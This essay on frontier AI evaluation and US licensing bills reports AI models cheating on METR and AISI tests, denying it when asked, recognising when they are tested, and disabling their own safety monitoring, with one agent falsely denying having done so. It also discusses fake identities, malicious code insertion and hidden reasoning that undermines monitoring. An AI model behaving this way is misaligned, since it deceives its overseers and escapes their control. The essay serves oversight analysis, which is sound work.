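In June, METR (2026) published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR often measures a model's time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

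METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

Each scoring rule is defensible, because a model that breaks into the answer key hasn't done the assigned task but may have shown a more worrying skill. METR didn't consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but to do so it needed other test scores from OpenAI, the model's developer, as well as the long-term trend.

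Sol was not unusual. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on cyber tasks, and all five cheated. Most didn't admit it when asked.

An inconclusive test can still lead to action. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. A regulator required to prove the model dangerous could not have acted on the same result.

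### Not yet over the biology threshold

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. No single score defines the higher threshold, so Anthropic has to judge from many tests whether a model has reached it.

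Anthropic put Mythos 5 below the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and in November it decided that Mythos 5.2 was still below the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

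Simple arithmetic is one reason to share that doubt. Suppose a weapons project has ten stages and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete the whole project about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). A later model that gets each stage right 90% of the time would complete it about 35% of the time. Testers who examined the stages separately would see a moderate improvement, although the chance of completing the project had risen about twelvefold.

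### 153 novices in a laboratory

Biology tests for AI models usually consist of questions, but making a virus also takes manual skill and patience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, describes the closest AI testing has come to a phase 3 drug trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

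Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it. The difference was not significant.

Those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling the results from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from a 26% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within two months. It is much weaker evidence about people with a basic technical background, the group that Anthropic's lower threshold concerns.

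The models were also dated by the time the results came out in February 2026. A regulator could require a trial like this for every release, but recruitment, eight weeks of laboratory work and the analysis would take longer than some developers now leave between versions. It would be more practical to run large trials occasionally and use them to find out which quick tests predict their results. Drug regulators have to check surrogate endpoints in much the same way.

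### Models that recognize a test

Capability tests measure what a model can do if it tries, and behavior tests measure whether it lies, cheats or exceeds its instructions when it has the opportunity.

Such tests can stop a release. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reuters reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. The decision had the effect of a refused license, although OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself.

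GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version released in November, took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks but showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to build a device to detect emissions tests.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 models would misbehave in real use, and that a test catches 80 of them without failing any good ones. Of the 920 models that pass, 20 are bad, or about 2%. Now suppose that the bad models recognize the test three-quarters of the time and behave well when they do. The test then catches only 20 of them, so 80 of the 980 that pass are bad, or about 8%, which is only slightly below the 10% among all 1,000 models.

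Signs that a model suspects it is being tested make an improvement in its behavior harder to interpret. They don't prove that the model is hiding anything, since it can notice that a scenario looks artificial and act as it would have otherwise. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehavior was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

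### Reading a model's reasoning

An examiner who doesn't trust a model's behavior can try to look inside it. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes as it works and try to identify what those numbers represent. If they find a mechanism that reliably produces deception, the developer has something specific to repair. But researchers can't yet interpret an entire frontier model, so failing to find such a mechanism is only weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

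An examiner can more easily read the chain of thought, the text that many models write while working through a problem. If a model writes down a plan to deceive its user, the examiner has unusually clear evidence. A harmless chain of thought is less conclusive, because the model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Developers can also spoil this evidence by training a model until its reasoning looks acceptable, which may teach it to conceal its intentions. METR praised OpenAI for avoiding such training.

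This kind of evidence seems to be getting worse. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have more control over what their reasoning shows. AISI thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning as a source of evidence.

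A model can become harder to monitor while becoming safer in other ways, as Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) noted when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that Astra resisted jailbreaks significantly better than Sol. A licensing examiner who tested only jailbreak resistance would have recorded an improvement and missed that Astra was harder to monitor.

### Harm before the release test

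Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model inside a company might also interfere with the training of its successor. Much of the risk inside a company depends on its precautions, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testers cannot check those by querying the finished model.

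By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A few days later it described two more recent cases, which ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could have been benign persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation.

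Incidents like these are the most direct evidence an examiner can get, because they happened during real work rather than in a test that may not resemble it. A count of incidents is harder to interpret. A company with excellent monitoring may report more incidents than a careless one, and an agent that disables a monitor also removes part of the record. An examiner who sees a low count needs to know how much of the company's use the monitors covered and whether anyone had tested them.

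After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its defenses, and it held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted one of those runs on August 28, after setting new safety and security requirements. A model must now pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's own staff can use it. This works like a permit that OpenAI issues to itself, and it covers internal use, which a government license to sell would miss.

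In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

### What embedded assessors may see and publish

In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, somewhat like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. The evaluators are supposed to see that material and tell the public what they conclude from it.

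OpenAI's Sam Altman had also promised "employee-like access", but the agreements the company announced on November 16 are narrower. They cover Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Assessor | What it examines | What the company can keep out of its reports |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks across the company, with employee-like access | Sensitive information, but METR can say whether its findings depended on it |
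| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control; six people for four months | Confidential information, and employees' remarks that nobody has confirmed |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally |
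| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they get any access beyond what the two sides have agreed. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. The assessors will work with at least one internal-only model, the type that led the Hugging Face attack, but can't publish results about it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

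According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Critics think these arrangements make it too hard to find what the company hasn't thought to show. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that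 it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This is a fair defense of a pilot, but the FAA had a similar problem with the 737 MAX, when its specialists couldn't ask about a change because they didn't know Boeing had made it.

Even when an examiner has employee-like access, the public can't check its results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers that evidence was missing.

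The assessment did reveal how large a speedup Anthropic had estimated privately, which its public report had left vague. In August the company had reported a significant speedup that had not yet reached twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was literally consistent with these figures, but a reader could easily have assumed a much smaller speedup.

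None of these assessors can stop a release or a training run. Their agreements are voluntary, and an assessor that hopes for deeper access next year has some reason to avoid conflict with the developer. When METR tested Sol under an earlier arrangement, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

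### Government testers

AISI, founded in 2023, is part of Britain's technology department. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It is a research organization with no licensing power, so it can't stop a model from launching. Its American counterpart, CAISI, can't block a release either. While CAISI was under orders not to publish its assessments, METR, which is outside government, could tell the public more about a model than CAISI could.

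Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI, while Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that became CAISI. The American sum was at most a tenth of the $100 million that *Certified Safe* gives as the cost of a large training run. These early sums don't show what either body can afford now. In July 2026 testers told Axios that computing costs were soaring and that they were getting far less time with models before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

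Government testers can answer questions that no single developer is well placed to study. AISI compared leading downloadable models with the best closed ones. On cyber tasks, the downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A licensing agency could use figures like these to estimate how long refusing to license a closed model would keep its abilities from becoming widely available.

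The tests themselves can be hazardous. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cyber testing. For example, the models tried to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into an open-source project. A government that wants to examine such models needs secure computers and people to monitor the tests.

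An examiner also needs a right to see the evidence. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Pip White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on December 4, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026) replied that day, in a letter with the same title, that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report, but not to keep it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He gave Anthropic until December 11. A licensing authority in the same position could refuse to approve the next model until it had seen the report.

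## Bills that would require permission to train or release AI

Members of Congress introduced three notable bills in 2025 and 2026 that would give the federal government more control over frontier models, and two other proposals circulated as drafts without bill numbers. Only one of the five, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would clearly create a license. The others would mostly let a developer go ahead unless someone stepped in.

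### Banning superintelligence and licensing the rest

In September 2026, Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled what is now H.R. 10538. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban developing or deploying either kind. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face "the corporate death penalty".

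The bill would also pause development of less powerful but still "advanced" AI until a new cabinet department is running and has written its rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get the department's approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The ban would also cover "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions.

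Wilkins (2026) writes in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department's secretary would decide what counts as advanced and could change the threshold over time. The secretary would also get complete access to companies' digital and physical infrastructure. This is by far the strictest permission requirement in any of the five proposals. But the pause would continue until the department wrote the list of requirements, which *Certified Safe* also did not specify.

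The sponsors argue that they are only enforcing what the industry promised. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office points to earlier statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would stop or pause development if their safeguards were no longer adequate for their models.

### A compulsory test with no pass mark

In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted to require licenses for AI deployment. Their later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), is milder. According to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket, it covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Energy Department could change that threshold by rule if Congress approved.

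The bill would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing program and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. It would prohibit anyone from deploying a covered system without taking part, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. That minimum is only 4% of revenue for the hypothetical company in the earlier example, which earns $25 million a day, but the bill sets no maximum.

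The department's testers would need to be about as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and they would give the developer a formal report. But the bill doesn't make release depend on the test results, so a developer could still sell a model that did terribly on every test. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests, so officials might be able to delay a launch by working slowly.

The program is meant to collect evidence for a later law. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend permanent oversight, including any licensing requirements. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Anderljung and colleagues recommended roughly this order in 2023, with tests before licenses. In the meantime the government would know more about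 dangerous models but have no new power to stop them.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, according to the legal research group LawAI. He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her. In June 2026 they published a broad discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). In July they turned part of it into a bill, H.R. 9925.

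The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts heavier duties on bigger companies:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; report on risks from internal use |
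| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed private assessor |

A large developer must register by filing a statement and paying a fee before it can legally develop or run a frontier model, but officials can't reject the company on safety grounds when it files. The incident rules are better than California's because they cover stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody gets hurt. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but never lower them, which is an odd choice when training keeps getting cheaper.

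The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes a bill about audits and transparency. Section 8 of the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The catastrophe would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. It would also have to involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

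The bill would override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. The override has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their first federal frameworks, so companies could spend months under neither set of rules unless Congress changes the timing.

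### Two drafts

Senate Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a similar bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block some releases, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who should run the tests.

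Anthropic gave its own draft bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on October 16. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block the model.

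Anthropic's leaked draft bill would override state laws much as the FRONTIER Act does. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In June, Quartz (2026) had reported that Anthropic thought state rules should stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposals. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

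| | Sanders–Casar | Hawley–Blumenthal | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Advanced" AI, as the department defines it | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations; more duties for bigger companies | Most advanced models | Frontier models |
| Stage | Before development and before release | Training and release | Any, including internal use | Release | Release or use |
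| Evidence | Company plans, department reviews | Energy Department tests | Company reports, private assessments | Under negotiation | Private evaluations, Commerce's own case |
| Who can say no | New department | Nobody, if the developer takes part | Secretary of Commerce | Federal government | Federal court |
| What they must find | Left to future rules | Only that the developer didn't take part | Imminent catastrophic risk, on "adequate evidence" | Model is unsafe | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm |
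| Appeal | Not in sponsors' summary | No special procedure | Commerce hearing, then federal court | Federal court | Court decides before any order |
| State laws | Not in sponsors' summary | No override | Overrides frontier safety laws | Overrides AI laws | Overrides frontier safety laws and state suspensions |

### Private auditors written into law

The FRONTIER Act's licensing regime covers auditors rather than developers. An organization that wants to assess the largest developers would have to show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It could lose its license if those methods became obsolete.

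Licensed assessors would have much stronger rights than METR or Apollo Research have negotiated. A developer would have to give them unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. At least every six months, the assessor would send a report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it would do about any problems, and the assessor would have seven more days to say whether that was enough.

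The bill does less to make developers follow an assessor's advice. It sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing to cooperate with an assessor, but not for rejecting that advice. Later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. Without such regulations, a developer could refuse to fix a problem and carry on, as long as it reported its refusal accurately.

The assessor would also face conflicting pressures. The developer chooses the assessor, and few companies spend $10 billion on AI in three years, so losing one client could be ruinous. But an assessor could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a good enough fix. Recommending many fixes would help protect the license but could drive away the client. It isn't clear which pressure would be stronger, and the sponsors seem to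 have been unsure too, since the bill calls for GAO to report every year on the assessors' independence.

Anthropic's draft wouldn't require a license, but it has the same conflict of interest. Its evaluators would register with Commerce and certify their own qualifications. Hashim quotes LawAI's Charlie Bullock, who expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rule would stop a developer from paying for a favorable result, but the developer could still switch to a more lenient evaluator the next year.

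### One developer under three bills

A hypothetical company has $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over the past three years. In January it plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. By July the model is finished and the company's engineers are using it. The company wants to sell it in September, but its testers can't rule out that the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack costing billions of dollars. This example assumes that each bill is already law and its agency is operating.

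Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the company submits its plan in January, and the department can object before training starts. In July, officials could decide that the model has a prohibited capability and supervise its removal. If they are unsure, the company still can't launch in September, because it needs their approval.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers a company once it takes steps to start training a model. The company must give the Energy Department whatever material the testers need, but nobody can stop the training run. Nor can anyone stop the company's engineers from using the model before release, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to outsiders. Even if the testers confirm in their report that the model is dangerous, the company can still release it.

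Under the FRONTIER Act, the company files its yearly statement and starts training without waiting for approval. In July its assessor has to decide whether the uncertain test result amounts to an imminent catastrophic risk. If the assessor thinks so, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.

If the Secretary serves a provisional order on August 1, the company has until August 11 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order ends by September 15. To keep the model off the market after that, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The final order lasts 90 days, until December 14, and each renewal requires new findings. If neither the assessor nor the Secretary considers the risk imminent, the company publishes its report on the model and launches in September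 as planned.

### Who has to prove what?

The three outcomes differ mostly because of who has the burden of proof when nobody is sure whether a release is safe. OpenAI faced that uncertainty with Astra in August. An inconclusive test is a reason to wait if the developer has to prove safety, but a reason to allow the release if the government has to prove danger.

Neither rule is always right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model brings the public $3 billion in benefits unless it causes a disaster, and that blocking it brings nothing. If the disaster would cost *H* billion dollars, blocking the model is better when the probability of disaster is above 3/(3 + *H*).

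| Cost of the disaster | Block if its probability is above |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 75% |
| $100 billion | 2.9% |
| $1 trillion | 0.3% |

A judge who asked whether a disaster was more likely than not would block too readily in the first row and far too rarely in the other two. The FRONTIER Act sensibly requires assessors to weigh the probability and size of a catastrophe against a model's benefits. But current tests can't distinguish a 0.3% risk from a 3% one, so the outcome still depends heavily on which side the rules favor when the evidence is unclear.

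The FRONTIER Act mostly leaves emergency orders to the government's judgment. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, that describes when the risk exists, not when the disaster would happen, so a Secretary could apply it to any model that already poses a foreseeable and material risk. Companies would argue for a narrower reading.

The Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at the hearing, but can appoint the person who runs it. A federal court can later overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Under that standard, judges check whether officials reasoned properly rather than deciding the technical question themselves. Courts can't review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The June export restrictions took Fable offline for 19 days, and a provisional order of that length could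 end before a judge considered whether it was justified. The Secretary would have to explain the order to Congress within three days, but wouldn't have to publish it at the time.

At the other extreme, Anthropic's draft would have the court decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Hashim cites Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. In the example, the judge would have explicit instructions to count the $3 billion but none to count *H*.

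Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved. As Hashim acknowledges, the executive branch has treated the company capriciously, and a court could stop an official from blocking a model to help a competitor. Cimino said the draft doesn't include everything the company wants in law, in a reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz replies that circulating a bill still shows what a company would accept.

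The FRONTIER Act offers developers one protection against a repeat of what happened in June. Section 8 would be the government's only legal route to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to use export law if they gave a different reason.

### Would the ban cover models already on sale?

Sanders announced the superintelligence ban on the day OpenAI released Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. The bill's first definition of superintelligence covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, so if Brockman is right, Astra may already be a system the bill would ban.

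The precursor list is even broader, because it includes the capacity to "deceive humans". Most of the models that Britain's AI Security Institute caught cheating didn't admit it, which is at least some evidence that they have this capacity. If the final rules applied the phrase literally, they could ban every frontier model now on sale.

Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems. According to the summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to repair a model instead of destroying it. That would work for a capability such as resisting shutdown, if developers can find a reliable way to remove it. It wouldn't help with a model that meets the main definition, because a company that removed the model's general competence would not have much left to sell. Supporters could reply that if current models do match people at most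 tasks, the definition is fine and Congress is late. But then the bill would ban today's products, and members of Congress should know that when they vote.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill avoids this difficulty. ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) shows that the bill's definition requires a system to have "all of the characteristics" on a list. The bill uses the defined term to direct research, not to impose prison sentences.

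### China

Critics of the pause worry that China would keep developing AI. In September President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Some people in the tech industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

The length of the pause matters a great deal. It would last until the new department had its rules, and even the FRONTIER Act gives a much smaller office 180 days to write its own. If the department took a year, the pause would be longer than closed models' lead over downloadable ones on cyber tasks, which the British institute puts at four to seven months. That figure doesn't measure the American lead over China, but Chinese companies publish some very capable downloadable models.

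Sanders replies that it is irresponsible to let companies make their products more advanced if their leaders admit to losing control of them. His argument is strong if the main danger is a model that nobody can control, since it hardly matters which country builds such a model first, but weaker if the danger is a hostile government with better cyberweapons. The bill would make an international ban official American policy and use export controls to pursue it, but the domestic pause wouldn't depend on other countries agreeing.

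The objection is much weaker against the other proposals. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act, training would continue by default. An emergency order would normally stop one company's model while its American competitors kept working. China also makes its own companies wait before launching public chatbots, though not before training them.

### Is a model speech?

American courts are very suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that cinemas had to submit films to a board of censors. The Court held that a censor who wants to stop a film must promptly go to court and prove that the law can forbid it, and that any restraint in the meantime must be brief.

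If releasing a model counts as speech, Anthropic's draft comes closest to meeting this standard, because Commerce has to go to court first. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would be harder to defend, though the act lets companies raise constitutional claims immediately. A general approval requirement like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill would be the hardest to defend.

Courts have not settled whether a model is speech. The best precedent for developers involves Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the export licensing rules for such programs violated the First Amendment. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could rule again.

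The panel's reasoning depended on programmers using source code to communicate ideas to one another, and nobody reads a few trillion model weights that way. The government could argue that it is regulating what a model does, not what anyone says, and cite *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). In that case, the Court let a city require permits for large gatherings in parks without the *Freedman* safeguards because the permits didn't depend on the content of anyone's speech. This argument fits a rule about escaping human control fairly well, but is weaker for a ban on models that can "deceive humans", since officials enforcing it would have to judge what the model says.

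Limits on research would be more vulnerable to free-speech challenges than limits on products, because a scientific paper is plainly speech. Courts might uphold a ban on developing superintelligence as a restriction on running certain experiments, but probably not if prosecutors used it against someone for publishing a method.

Even reporting duties carry some legal risk. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A report on whether a model can help build a weapon is more technical and less political, so a court may well treat it differently.

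### What happens on January 3

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill after September 29, 2025, the day it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after July 23, the day it was introduced and sent to two House committees.

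In November, Wilkins described the Sanders-Casar bill as gaining momentum, but it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would support it. Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess and said in September that he might hold another. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic was still promising to revise its draft.

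The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then expires. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts over in committee.

Democrats will then have a majority in Congress, and Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants a pause on advanced AI to top the agenda "on day one". But Trump will still be president and could veto bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A bill with sponsors from both parties therefore has a much better chance than the ban. Democrats may also see less need to give up state laws in exchange for a federal one.
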